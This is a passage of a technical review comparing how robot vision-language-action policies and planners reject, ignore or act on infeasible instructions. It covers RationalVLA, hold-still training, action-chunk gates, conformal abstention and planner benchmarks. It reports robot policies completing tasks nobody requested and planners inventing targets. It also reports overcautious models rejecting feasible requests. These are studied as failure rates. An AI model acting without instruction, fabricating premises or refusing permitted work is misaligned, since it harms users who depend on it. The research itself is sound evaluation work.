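$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}$ measures how well the motor policy removes noise from demonstrated movements. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLM}}$ is the usual next-token loss on the chat reply, including the final ACT or REJ. Song and colleagues give it a weight of 100 because the language model has to learn two new tokens.

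The third part keeps the goal vector in a form that the motor policy can already use. If $c$ is CLIP's encoding of a plain description of the task, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = 1 - \cos(c, z)$$

This is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Since $c$ stays fixed, only $z$ changes.

Training has two stages. For the first 5,000 steps, the motor policy stays frozen while the language model learns to produce vectors that suit it. Without this stage, the mismatch between the two networks would make early training unstable. For the next 30,000 steps, both networks train together.

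In Leap-VLA, a text weight of 1 damaged the policy's movements. RationalVLA's weight of 100 therefore looks risky, although the two weights aren't directly comparable because the systems' losses differ in size. RationalVLA also has some protection, since its text loss adjusts only the language model and can affect the movements only through $z$.

### What each design can pass on

Song and colleagues compare RationalVLA with two simpler designs. In one, they fine-tune RoboFlamingo, a VLA policy that adapts a vision-language model to output actions, to answer "no" to defective instructions. Any information the network extracts from the instruction can in principle influence the movement, but fine-tuning on robot data tends to erode the network's original language ability.

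The other design puts a separate vision-language model, either LLaVA or GPT-4o, in front of the motor policy to check whether the robot can carry out the instruction. If the model classifies the instruction as feasible, the motor policy receives the original sentence and has to interpret it with its own, much weaker text encoder.

One instruction in the real-robot trials was "Elevate the Citrullus lanatus specimen", which means "lift the watermelon". GPT-4o may well be able to interpret the Latin name, but it can pass on only its approval, so the motor policy still has to interpret the Latin. RationalVLA instead passes on a vector that the language model computed after interpreting the phrase. This vector can represent the watermelon, but a person can't read it to check which object it represents.

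A gatekeeper could also rewrite the instruction in simple words before passing it on. Shentu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA to do this for an existing policy in Language Table, a simulated block-pushing benchmark. On tasks that required reasoning about the scene, LLaVA's commands worked about as well as giving the policy the correct simple command. Passing the policy a vector instead worked as well or better. Song and colleagues did not test a gatekeeper that rewrites instructions, so their results don't show that a vector is the only way to pass information from the language model to the policy.

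### The RAMA test

Each rollout in the RAMA benchmark begins with a defective instruction, followed by five feasible CALVIN tasks in a scene not used in training. GPT-4 paraphrased the instructions for these tasks, so their wording is also new. The rollout ends at the first feasible task the robot fails.

The main score is the average number of tasks completed. If $p_k$ is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes at least $k$ tasks, the score for RationalVLA is

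$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k = 0.743 + 0.583 + 0.423 + 0.300 + 0.207 = 2.26$$

With the same motor policy, GPT-4o averaged 1.30 tasks and LLaVA averaged 1.21. RationalVLA completed all five tasks in 20.7% of rollouts, compared with 6.2% for the GPT-4o system.

The response to the defective instruction earns no points, so rejecting it helps only if acting on it would have interfered with a later task. A robot that moves its arm without touching anything gets the same score as one that refuses. A robot scores zero if it rejects every instruction, because five of them are feasible tasks.

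Acting on an infeasible instruction can make a later task fail. In one example, an instruction refers to an orange block that isn't in the scene, and the fine-tuned RoboFlamingo puts the red block in the cabinet instead. The next instruction is to lift the red block from the table. The robot can't find it there and runs out of time, which ends the chain after 76 seconds with no tasks completed. RationalVLA outputs REJ for the orange block instruction, leaves the red block where it is, and completes all five tasks in 48 seconds.

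The instruction to lift the red block was valid at the start of the rollout, but RoboFlamingo's mistake made its premise false. If the next task had been to open the drawer, moving the red block might have done no harm.

### How much of the gain comes from rejection

Song and colleagues also ran the five paraphrased tasks without a defective instruction before them. Comparing the two tests shows how much the defective instruction lowers each system's performance.

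| System | Trained on RAMA's defective instructions | First task completed, without → with a defective instruction | Average tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor policy alone | Yes, to hold still | 65.2% → 43.7% | 1.42 → 0.88 |
| RoboFlamingo | Yes, to answer "no" | 62.0% → 46.0% | 1.25 → 1.11 |
| LLaVA as gatekeeper | No, prompted | – → 59.8% | – → 1.21 |
| GPT-4o as gatekeeper | No, prompted | 65.2% → 64.3% | 1.42 → 1.30 |
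| RationalVLA | Yes, to output REJ | 80.9% → 74.3% | 2.48 → 2.26 |

The RoboFlamingo average used here, 1.11, is the sum of its five success rates, although the paper prints 1.18. The abstract gives RationalVLA's lead over the best baseline as 0.94 tasks, while the results table gives 0.96.

On average, RationalVLA completed 1.06 more tasks than the GPT-4o system without a defective instruction and 0.96 more with one. Its lead therefore comes from carrying out paraphrased instructions better, and the test provides no evidence that it rejects defective ones better. Adding the defective instruction reduced the average number of completed tasks by about 9% for RationalVLA and 8% for the GPT-4o system. On the first task, where any leftover damage from the defective instruction should be easiest to see, RationalVLA lost 6.6 points and the GPT-4o system lost 0.9.

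This comparison has two weaknesses. The figures for the GPT-4o system without a defective instruction are those of the motor policy alone, on the assumption that GPT-4o would approve every feasible instruction. If it would reject some, the defective instruction lowered performance even less than the table suggests. The figures for the motor policy alone without a defective instruction are identical to those that Shentu and colleagues published for its original version, so they probably don't come from the version trained to hold still. Some of the motor policy's large drop may therefore be a side effect of that training.

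The GPT-4o result is somewhat surprising, because prompted models can be overcautious. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) asked three closed-source models whether a photograph contained enough evidence to answer a question. The models caught 94.9% of the unanswerable questions but accepted only 68.4% of the answerable ones. If GPT-4o had rejected 31.6% of feasible RAMA instructions, regardless of whether the motor policy could carry them out, success on the first task would have fallen to about 45%.

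### Training and architecture change together

RationalVLA was trained on RAMA data, while the gatekeepers were only prompted. Song and colleagues explain that training signals can't pass between two separate models, but a gatekeeper can learn which instructions to reject without a signal from the motor policy. Fine-tuning LLaVA on the same instructions and labels would have shown whether joint training helps with rejection or whether the labels are enough.

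A trained model can also exploit RAMA's telltale wording. In visual question answering, He and Chen found that a small classifier that never saw the image could predict with 90% accuracy whether questions in one existing benchmark were answerable. They built their own benchmark by removing questions whose wording revealed this, and the same kind of classifier scored 48% on it, about chance. RAMA has not been filtered this way.

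Two ablations, tests that remove one part of a system, explain more about the movements than about the rejections. Without the CLIP loss, RationalVLA's average fell from 2.26 to 1.04 tasks, below both gatekeeper systems. A vector is therefore useful only if the motor policy can interpret it. Without the chat-style wording of requests and replies, the average fell to 1.48, perhaps because that wording is closer to the language model's original training data.

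Neither ablation removes REJ. The closest existing comparison is Shentu and colleagues' system, which has the ACT token and nearly the same loss but isn't in the RAMA results. On paraphrased CALVIN tasks without defective instructions, it averaged 1.78 and RationalVLA averaged 2.48. Song and colleagues argue that learning when to output REJ also improves the model's reasoning about images, which could explain some of that gap. Training RationalVLA without the defective instructions would test this.

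### Impossible motions

Of RAMA's six types of defect, impossible motions led to the lowest average number of completed tasks, and out-of-context requests were among the easiest. Song and colleagues attribute the poor result on impossible motions to how deceptive the instructions are. In "Step on the red block", the block exists and only the verb is wrong, so the model has to know what a gripper can do. An out-of-context request such as "Harvest the moonlight to water the invisible plants" has little in common with any feasible instruction.

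The scoring may exaggerate the difference. If the model mistakenly accepts an instruction about a real red block, the arm can disturb the block, whereas accepting the one about moonlight may not lead to any action that affects a later task. The two types could therefore receive different scores even if the model correctly rejected both at the same rate. Counting how often the model outputs REJ for each type would show whether the rejection rates differ.

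### Trials on a real arm

Song and colleagues also tested RationalVLA on an AgileX Piper arm, with 20 rollouts per task. Each of three tasks paired an infeasible instruction with a feasible one:

- The user asks for a watermelon that isn't there, then wants the pepper in the bowl.
- The user wants the grape in a cup that isn't there, then the watermelon in the bowl.
- The user wants the watermelon in the yellow bowl, but the watermelon is out of reach. The next request is to stack the yellow bowl on the green one.

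RationalVLA succeeded in 48 of 60 rollouts (80%) and the GPT-4o system in 5 (8.3%). The motor policy alone never succeeded. RationalVLA succeeded in 90% of the rollouts with the out-of-reach watermelon, where the object is visible and the model has to judge the arm's range.

As in simulation, most of the gap between RationalVLA and the GPT-4o system was present even without an infeasible instruction. On three single tasks with unfamiliar wording, such as the one that names the watermelon in Latin, RationalVLA succeeded in 85% of rollouts and the GPT-4o system in 16.7%. The single tasks mostly differ from the feasible halves of the paired tasks, but putting the pepper in the bowl is in both sets. When an infeasible instruction came first, successes on that task went from 15 to 16 out of 20 for RationalVLA, from 4 to 3 for the GPT-4o system, and from 4 to 0 for the motor policy alone. Both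 ways of rejecting instructions seem to have protected the later task, although the numbers are small.

### A token or a written reply

RationalVLA's published refusal template only repeats the request, as in "Sorry, I can not lift the orange block", so the user can't tell whether the block is missing, out of reach or unsafe to lift. IVA's reply about the safe and the jar includes a reason and a suggestion, so the user can correct either the reason or the suggestion.

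More specific tokens could provide some of that information, as the "undefined" and "blocked" labels do in *ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers*. A program could respond to "undefined" by asking the user about the missing object, and to "blocked" by asking someone to clear the table. The supplement to *GSVA* adds that tokens let the model reject each of several missing objects separately, while SESAME, a segmentation system that substitutes a similar object from the picture, may have no defined behaviour in that case. If both the grape and the cup were missing, RationalVLA's single REJ would not show which objects were missing.

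Tokens are also easy to adjust. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained a text-only language model to begin each reply with either a "refuse" or a "respond" token. For an input $x$, the model refuses when

$$p(\text{refuse} \mid x) > T$$

where the user chooses the threshold $T$. Given the question of when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man", the model corrects the false premise at a low threshold and invents the date 1952 at a high one. Changing $T$ trades missed refusals against unnecessary ones without retraining. With a separate token for each type of refusal, a user can adjust one type and leave the others alone. A robot's owner could use this to make it strict about dangerous requests and more lenient about unusual verbs.

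RationalVLA would need a small change to work this way, because its token comes at the end of the reply. Once the model has written "Sorry, I can not lift the orange block", REJ is almost certain to follow, so its probability at that point is a poor measure of how close the decision was. The probability of "Sorry" as the first word would be a better one. Moving ACT or REJ to the front of the reply would also work, but the ACT vector would then lack information from the written reply.

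A token and the text that goes with it can disagree. Jain and colleagues note that a refusal token doesn't guarantee a refusal message, and He and Chen call this kind of mismatch "route drift". To reduce it, they compare how easily the model produces the correct reply after the right decision token and after the wrong one. If $N$ is the average negative log-probability of the reply's tokens, the added loss is

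$$\max\left(0,\; \delta - (N_{\text{wrong}} - N_{\text{right}})\right)$$

The loss is zero when the correct reply is less likely after the wrong token than after the right one by at least the margin $\delta$. With this loss and several other changes, a 7-billion-parameter model chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 88.67% of test cases, up from 59.33%.

Such a mismatch could be dangerous in a robot, because the user reads the sentence while the arm follows the token. If RationalVLA wrote "Sorry, I can not lift the orange block" and then output ACT, the arm would move after the user had read a refusal. A program could compare the sentence with the token before each movement and hold the arm still if they don't match.

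## Stopping an existing policy with prompts, gates and hold-still training

IVA had to learn a new kind of output, a written objection, and RationalVLA had to learn a rejection token. Someone who already has a working policy may prefer a simpler fix, such as an extra sentence in the prompt, a check before the first movement, or a short round of further training. Jang and colleagues tested one fix of each kind and judged all three by whether the arm stayed still.

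### What counts as not starting

All their rollouts use the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, where a robot can do any of ten tasks. They used 200 starting states, 20 from each task's file, that differ slightly in the objects' positions. They ran each instruction from the same states with the same random seeds, so differences between conditions come from the instruction.

| Type of instruction | Example | Desired response |
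|---|---|---|
| Valid | "put the bowl on the plate" | Do the task |
| Empty | An empty string | Hold still |
| Neutral | "do something", "the sky is blue" | Hold still |
| Nonsense | "xxx" | Hold still |
| Absent object | "open the refrigerator door" | Hold still |
| Impossible action | "paint the cabinet red" | Hold still |

All of these labels are clear except the one for "do something", which is debatable because a person who says that might be happy with any of the ten tasks.

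Each rollout lasts up to 300 steps and falls into one of four categories:

- **Completion:** the robot achieves the goal of any of the ten tasks, whether or not anyone asked for it.
- **Attempt:** the gripper touches an object or fixture, but the robot completes nothing.
- **Non-contact motion:** the gripper touches nothing but moves 5 cm or more from its starting position.
- **Non-start:** the robot completes nothing, touches nothing and stays within 5 cm.

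The 5 cm limit separates holding still from reaching by a wide margin. An arm under a hold command moves a few millimetres at most, while reaching for an object takes tens of centimetres.

The standard LIBERO score can't distinguish these outcomes, because it checks only the task that the starting state was made for. In 200 rollouts with an empty instruction, one GR00T N1.7 checkpoint completed one of the ten tasks 63.0% of the time, but its standard score was 6.5%, which makes it look as if the robot hardly did anything.

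Even a count of all completed tasks can understate how much a robot does. With an empty instruction, SmolVLA, a small policy, completed a task in only 2.5% of 200 rollouts, but the stove was the first thing its gripper touched in 198 of them. When the instruction was "do something", it touched nothing in 153 rollouts. The arm still moved in every one of those, typically reaching 42 cm from where it began, far enough that someone working beside it would have had to get out of its way.

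### Six policies without an instruction

Jang and colleagues tested five public checkpoints and one they fine-tuned from a public GR00T N1.7 model. The table gives the share of rollouts in which each checkpoint completed any task.

| Checkpoint | Empty | "do something" | "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, official | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
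| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Evo-1 | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |

The policy started moving in every rollout in these cells. With an empty instruction, all six policies moved in every rollout, and five of them completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94.0% of rollouts.

$\pi_{0.5}$ and Fast-WAM mostly put the bowl on the plate, while the official GR00T checkpoint tended to put it on top of the cabinet. The starting scenes were identical, so this difference must come from the checkpoints and their training. These are only tendencies. When Jang and colleagues repeated GR00T rollouts from the same state with different random noise, the outcome matched in only 47% to 65% of cases.

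When told to do another of the kitchen's tasks, the two GR00T checkpoints nearly always did it. With an empty instruction, they completed that same task from the same states in only 3.0% and 5.0% of rollouts. So the instruction determined which task they performed, but it had no effect on whether they moved, since they always started moving even when told to do something impossible.

Jang and colleagues conclude that language determines which task the robot does, but not whether it starts. Their evidence for infeasible instructions comes from two checkpoints with the same architecture, and they tested instructions that name absent objects only on their own GR00T checkpoint and its hold-still variants.

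### Telling the policy not to move

The first remedy begins every prompt with the warning "if no task is given do not move". When the instruction is empty, the policy receives only the warning. The robot still started in every trial on all six checkpoints, whether the instruction was empty, neutral or nonsense. On three checkpoints, the warning increased the number of unrequested tasks the robot completed.

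The added sentence seems to have disrupted SmolVLA in general. It cut success on valid instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. The share of empty-instruction rollouts without contact rose from 0.5% to 30.0%, but the arm still moved at least 5 cm in all 60 of those no-contact rollouts.

This agrees with the mixed results that Hou and colleagues got from their premise-check prompt. Planners, by contrast, abstained more often when Yeke and colleagues gave them a defensive prompt. A planner's language model has learned to follow instructions about how to respond, whereas nothing in a VLA policy's training teaches it to treat "do not move" as anything other than more task description.

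Jang and colleagues tried only one wording and didn't test it on requests involving absent objects. Taken literally, the wording wouldn't apply to those requests, because being asked to open a missing refrigerator does give the robot a task.

### A gate on the first movement

The second remedy leaves the policy and its prompt alone and compares two of its outputs. It runs once, before the arm moves:

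1. The policy computes two action chunks from the same images and the same random seed, one for the given instruction and one for an empty string.
2. The gate measures the distance between the two chunks.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the policy runs normally for the rest of the rollout. Otherwise, the arm receives a zero-motion command throughout.

The gate determines whether the robot should move at all, based on the idea that a real instruction should change what the robot is about to do. Fang and colleagues use a similar contrast to strengthen the effect of language on a movement.

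Let $a_h(\ell)$ be the action at step $h$ of the chunk for instruction $\ell$, $a_h(\varnothing)$ the corresponding action for the empty string, and $H$ the number of steps in the chunk. The distance is

$$d = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left\lVert \frac{a_h(\ell) - a_h(\varnothing)}{s} \right\rVert_2$$

where the division by $s$ scales each dimension of the action by its usual spread, so that a dimension with large numbers doesn't dominate.

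The threshold $\tau$ is based on the policy's own randomness. These policies generate movements from random noise, so the same instruction gives a slightly different chunk each time. For each of 50 starting states, Jang and colleagues computed ten chunks for the valid instruction, each with a different seed. Ten chunks form 45 pairs, so the 50 states give 2,250 distances. They set $\tau$ at the 95th percentile of these distances, so only 5% of the differences due to noise alone are larger.

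For their own GR00T checkpoint, the threshold $\tau$ was 1.179, and the gate holds the arm when the distance is below it. The median distance was 0.227 for "do something", 0.175 for "xxx" and 2.670 for valid instructions. The gate held the arm in 199 of 200 rollouts with "do something" and 197 of 200 with "xxx", and let the policy run in 197 of 200 with valid instructions. An empty instruction is easy to detect because the two chunks are then identical and the distance is zero.

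The margin below the threshold is wide partly because both chunks use the same seed, which removes most of the noise that different seeds would add to the comparison. Two chunks for the same instruction with different seeds had a median distance of 0.591, more than twice the distance between "do something" and silence.

The gate worked on five of the six checkpoints, where it kept the arm from starting in at least 96% of rollouts with empty, neutral or nonsense input. It failed on $\pi_{0.5}$, where it let through 10.5% of rollouts with "do something" and 34.0% with "xxx", and also held the arm still on 22.0% of valid instructions.

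The valid instructions that the gate blocked came mostly from three tasks, including the one that $\pi_{0.5}$ most often performs without an instruction. This is a weakness of the method itself. If a policy already puts the bowl on the plate without an instruction, telling it to do so changes its actions very little, and the gate can treat the instruction as if none had been given.

The gate also doesn't work later in a task. Jang and colleagues compared GR00T's chunks for the ten valid instructions on the same observation. At the start, 11.1% of the pairs of chunks were closer together than $\tau$, but by step 75, when most arms had already touched something, 94.6% were. Once a movement is under way, the next chunk depends mostly on where the arm is, so the gate would also stop robots that were following valid instructions.

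These results may slightly overstate the gate's performance because the calibration data included the starting states used for testing. A larger limitation is that Jang and colleagues didn't test the gate on instructions involving absent objects or impossible actions. The gate measures whether an instruction changes the first movement, and many instructions with false premises do. "Put the white bowl on the plate" would probably produce an action chunk close to the one for the valid instruction about the black bowl and far from the one for an empty instruction, so the gate would let the arm move. The gate would hold the arm still only for infeasible instructions that the policy already treats like an empty string.

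### Training the policy to hold still

The third remedy changes the policy's weights. Jang and colleagues started from a public GR00T N1.7 checkpoint trained on another LIBERO suite and fine-tuned it for 5,000 steps on 200 LIBERO-Goal demonstrations. Roughly 15% of the samples taught the policy to hold still. In these, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, one of eight neutral sentences or a string of random letters. Their ordinary GR00T checkpoint had the same training without the replacements, so it serves as a control.

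They repeated the training with three random seeds. In 1,800 rollouts with an empty string, "do something" or "xxx" as the instruction, the resulting policies never completed a task, and they touched nothing in 98% to 100% of rollouts. The control completed a task in more than 60% of rollouts with the same inputs. The training worked by the standard of not interfering with the kitchen, and it caused no measurable loss in performance on valid instructions.

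It worked less well at keeping the arm in place. The table's "no task" columns cover those three inputs and six neutral sentences that weren't in the training data, such as "the coffee is hot".

| Training run | Non-starts, no task | Median furthest movement, no task | Non-starts, absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 87.5–100% | 2.6–3.4 cm | 0.0% |
| Seed 1 | 1.0–57.0% | 4.8–8.1 cm | 0.0% |
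| Seed 2 | 25.0–81.0% | 4.3–5.4 cm | 0.0% |

The policies had learned to output very small movements instead of none, and these add up. A drift of 8.1 cm over 300 steps is only about 0.3 mm per step if the arm moves in a straight line. The typical drift for seeds 1 and 2 is close to the 5 cm limit, which helps explain why their non-start rates vary so much between inputs. Rounding tiny commands to zero in software might solve this, but Jang and colleagues didn't try it.

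The last column shows a more serious failure. When the instruction named an absent object, all three policies still completed the kitchen's tasks about as often as the control.

### Learning what a bad instruction looks like

The policies also avoided contact after new sentences such as "the sky is blue", so they hadn't simply memorized the training sentences. The rule they had learned covered unfamiliar small talk but didn't extend to "open the refrigerator door" in a kitchen without a refrigerator.

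This happens because every example of holding still in the training data came with an empty string, small talk or random letters, while every command came with a movement. No command in the data was infeasible, so a policy can fit the data perfectly by deciding whether to move based only on whether the input sounds like a command, without checking the scene.

The results for individual sentences support this explanation. Each of the six absent-object sentences produced the same pattern of outcomes in all three hold-still policies and in the control, as if the extra training had not changed the response to commands. Earlier training may have contributed to the result for "Put both the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in the basket", because the starting checkpoint had already trained on demonstrations of that task from the LIBERO suite, but it can't explain the response to the refrigerator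 command.

A much simpler text filter, described by Jang and colleagues, would have done better on these six sentences. It accepts only instructions that contain a manipulation verb and otherwise use only words from the scene. It would reject all six because the kitchen has no banana, refrigerator, television, towel, soup or ketchup. However, the filter relies on being given a list of what is in the scene, which would need updating whenever an object was added or removed, and it would still accept "put the stove in the bowl".

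Adding infeasible commands to the hold-still examples, the obvious next step, may not be enough. Leap-VLA held still on mismatched instructions only when it had also learned to write out its reasons. That result comes from one system, but it is what one would expect if hold-still examples alone do too little to make a network compare the instruction with the image.

### Blocking empty commands

The simplest safeguard is to have software block all movement unless a command is present. This needs no training or threshold. Jang and colleagues call it a command-presence interlock and estimate its effect from their existing rollouts. For $\pi_{0.5}$, it would have prevented the 188 unrequested completions that followed an empty string, but not the 180 that followed "do something" or the 173 that followed "xxx".

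An interlock like this makes sense when an operator types and confirms every command. A robot that listens to speech may receive a fragment of someone else's conversation, a badly transcribed sentence or a request for an absent object, and the interlock lets all of these through because they aren't empty. If the commands come from a planner, the interlock passes on every mistake the planner makes.

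Some software fills in a missing instruction before it reaches the policy. The GR00T N1.7 interface in the LeRobot library, for example, replaces an empty string with "Perform the task." An interlock therefore has to check the user's original input, because the text the policy receives may always contain a command.

### Abstaining when a movement looks risky

Other researchers try to estimate how likely a policy is to fail, and stop it when the risk is too high. Such an estimate is useful only if it matches how often the policy actually fails. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines a perfectly calibrated policy as one whose confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds in 80% of the rollouts for which it reports 80% confidence.

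A common way to get better movements from an existing policy is to generate several candidate chunks, score them and execute the best one. Because the best candidate is still unsafe when all of them are, *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of executing none. "Unsafe" here means that the robot presses harder than the task's limit, which is 10 newtons above the peak force at the top end of the expert demonstrations, with a minimum of 50 newtons.

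A small network predicts the risk from camera features, the arm's state, the proposed chunk and a number that identifies the task. Singh and colleagues then calibrate a cutoff on past decisions with known outcomes. Let $s_i$ be the predicted risk of decision $i$, let $v_i$ be 1 if the chunk exceeded the force limit, and let $C$ be the set of calibration decisions. For a target rate $\varepsilon$, the robot uses the largest cutoff $\tau$ that satisfies

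$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \mathbb{1}\left[s_i \le \tau \text{ and } v_i = 1\right] \;\le\; \varepsilon - \frac{1}{|C|+1}$$

and abstains whenever the predicted risk is above it. With 375 calibration decisions and a target of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.0473, so the cutoff may let through at most 17 unsafe chunks. The published formula asks for the smallest such cutoff, but that would make the robot abstain every time, so the largest is presumably what Singh and colleagues intend.

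The method is a form of conformal risk control, whose guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor. The guarantee here is weaker than the paper states. The formula limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe, but the paper states its theorem for the share of executed decisions that are unsafe. If the robot executes 78% of decisions, a 5% limit on the first share allows up to 6.4% of executed decisions to be unsafe.

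In simulation, the method reduced OpenVLA-OFT's share of unsafe executions from 8.6% to 3.1%, while the robot still executed 80% of its decisions. A plain cutoff chosen on held-out data offers no guarantee but did almost as well on average, with 3.4% unsafe executions and 79% of decisions executed. Its results varied more between data splits.

Singh and colleagues also tested a simpler signal, the disagreement among the candidate chunks. They made the candidates by adding random noise to one chunk, so disagreement mostly measured the noise. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise and −0.007 with excessive force. When the variation came from the policy's own sampling instead, disagreement carried some information about safety, though less than the trained predictor did.

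*BOKBO* does not test instructions with false premises, and its design gives little reason to expect good results on them. The predictor receives the task number but not the wording of the instruction, so a request for a white bowl could affect its output only by changing the proposed movement. And if the robot gently picks up the black bowl instead, it stays within the force limit.

### Abstaining when a task looks unfamiliar

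Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, decide before the first movement whether the policy is facing something it can handle. They take the policy's internal representations of the image and the instruction, join them and compress the result into a vector $z$. They also describe the familiar training data as a few clusters, each with a centre $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ that records how far it spreads in each direction. The score is the distance to the nearest cluster, measured relative to that spread:

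$$S(z) = \min_k \sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (z-\mu_k)}$$

A small network turns the score into one of three decisions. "Act" runs the policy as usual. "Think" pauses while the policy's vision-language model describes the scene and lists subgoals, which are then added to the prompt. "Abstain" ends the attempt. Labels for unfamiliar situations come from rollout outcomes, with "think" used if the policy can recover and "abstain" if it still fails.

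Izzo and colleagues tested two policies, SmolVLA and $\pi_0$, on LIBERO and on versions of its tasks with changes such as moved objects or different surroundings. The system abstained in 682 of 1,440 rollouts, and by their count 641 of those (94%) would have failed. On a real arm, it abstained in 40 of 90 rollouts, and 34 of those would have failed.

None of these tests was designed around false premises. The hardest tasks on the real arm involved ambiguous instructions and objects missing from the training data, which is different from objects missing from the table. The robot attempted five of those 30 rollouts and succeeded in four, so at least some of the instructions were feasible. Abstaining on a feasible instruction may be sensible if the policy would have failed, but it is still a false rejection.

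It is unclear whether the score would detect a false premise. The system processes the instruction separately from the image and then places the two representations side by side. A strange combination, such as a request for a refrigerator in a kitchen where no instruction ever mentioned one, might land far from every cluster. But "Put the white bowl on the plate" differs from a training instruction by only one word, and the scene looks normal, so it might land close to a cluster and go undetected.

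The results also suggest that the classification depends mostly on the image, although a false premise usually changes only the text. On a scale where 100 means perfect classification into the three decisions, the score was 85.8 with images and text, 84.3 with images alone and 54.8 with text alone.

### Matching the instruction to an object

*ProGAL-VLA* (Darabi and Trivedi, 2026) comes closer to checking the instruction's premise. A planner reduces the instruction to a short goal such as "grasp green mug", and an object detector lists what is in the scene. An attention layer compares the goal with each object and gives the object a weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights summing to 1. The motor policy receives the weighted result but does not receive the instruction, so it can act only on something the detector has found.

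The weights also show how clear the match is. Their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$$

is close to 0 when one object has nearly all the weight, and 0.69 when two objects share it equally. Above a threshold, the robot outputs a token that asks for clarification. On instructions such as "pick up the block" with several blocks on the table, it asked in 81% of cases, compared with 9% for OpenVLA.

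Those instructions are ambiguous, and Darabi and Trivedi report no test with an absent object. Their method may not detect one, because the weights have to add up to 1 even if nothing matches. If the user asks for a safe and the closest thing on the table is a jar, most of the weight could go to the jar. The entropy would then be low, and the robot would pick up the jar without asking. If the user asks for an elephant, the weight might be spread evenly because nothing on the table resembles one, and the robot would ask a question. The method could therefore work better on absurd requests than on plausible mistakes.

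The supplement to *ProGAL-VLA* describes the matching step differently, as a filter that keeps the objects with the right attributes and then picks the one with the highest detector confidence. If the mug is missing, the filter would keep nothing. That would be a natural point to abstain, but the supplement has no rule for an empty result.

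## Planners that abstain, ask or search before the robot acts

After a filter finds no mug on the table, the system must still choose what the robot should do next. Many robot systems leave that choice to a planner, a vision-language model that writes steps such as "pick up the sponge" for a separate policy to carry out. The policy runs only when it receives a step, so the planner can abstain by writing a refusal or a question instead.

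Builders can use an off-the-shelf model as the planner without collecting new robot data. The drawback is that the robot then relies on the planner to avoid steps with false premises, because the policy will usually act on them. The GPT-4o gatekeeper that Song and colleagues compared with RationalVLA could only approve or block an instruction, but a planner can also reword it, ask the user a question or send the robot to look elsewhere.

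### How often planners abstain

Yeke and colleagues tested six vision-language models as planners on RoboAbstention, whose 6,069 instructions all call for abstention. Each model received a photograph, an instruction and a description of the robot's abilities, and replied with what it would do. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 26.4%, Llama 4 Maverick on 18.8%, GPT-5.4 on 12.9% and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, the only one designed for robot planning, abstained on 16.5%.

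The table gives the abstention rate for each category, averaged over the six models, with the lowest and highest rates.

| What is wrong with the instruction | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is missing | 41.3% | 10.4% (GPT-5.4) | 75.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| It depends on the user's taste | 25.0% | 5.0% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 60.3% (Gemini Robotics ER 1.6) |
| Its demands contradict each other | 23.7% | 5.4% (Qwen 3.5 27B) | 36.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
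| It needs a sense or ability the robot lacks | 17.9% | 7.2% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 44.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| The object or place is unspecified | 12.0% | 1.8% (Qwen 3.5 27B) | 23.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| The requested state already holds | 11.6% | 3.6% (GPT-5.4) | 28.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| The action is physically impossible | 9.3% | 2.0% (GPT-5.4) | 26.0% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Several objects fit the description | 2.6% | 0.0% (GPT-5.4) | 6.0% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

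On average, the models caught missing objects most often, but GPT-5.4 abstained far more often on contradictory instructions (29.0%) than on missing objects. The models almost never asked a question when an instruction was ambiguous. When two bowls fit the description, they picked one.

The standard prompt accounts for some of these low rates. It requires a reply that is "concise and action-oriented", defines the model's goal as responding "as the robot attempting to complete the task", and does not include the option to refuse or ask. The rates therefore show what planners do under a prompt that encourages action, and may be a poor measure of what they can detect. They also cover only models available in May 2026, and there seem to be no published RoboAbstention results for newer planners.

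Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have had an advantage because it also wrote the scene descriptions on which the labels were based. If it overlooks the same object in a photograph both when describing the scene and when planning, its mistaken refusal counts as correct.

GPT-5.4 Mini generally abstained less often when it reasoned more. It abstained on 14.2% of instructions without reasoning, 14.8% at the low setting, 11.6% at medium and 9.8% at high. For missing objects, the rate fell with each increase in reasoning, from 12.7% to 4.6%. Yeke and colleagues suggest that more reasoning helps a model devise a workaround, but they varied the reasoning level for only this model. Model size made little difference, with GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions all abstaining on between 12.5% and 14.2% of instructions.

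### What planners do instead of abstaining

GPT-5.4 failed to abstain on 5,289 instructions. Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini describe the failures and sort the descriptions into groups. In the largest group (964 replies), the planner chose one of several possible targets without asking. In another 702, it treated an uncertain object as confirmed by the image. It invented a target in 430, in one case planning to pick up a red card that did not exist.

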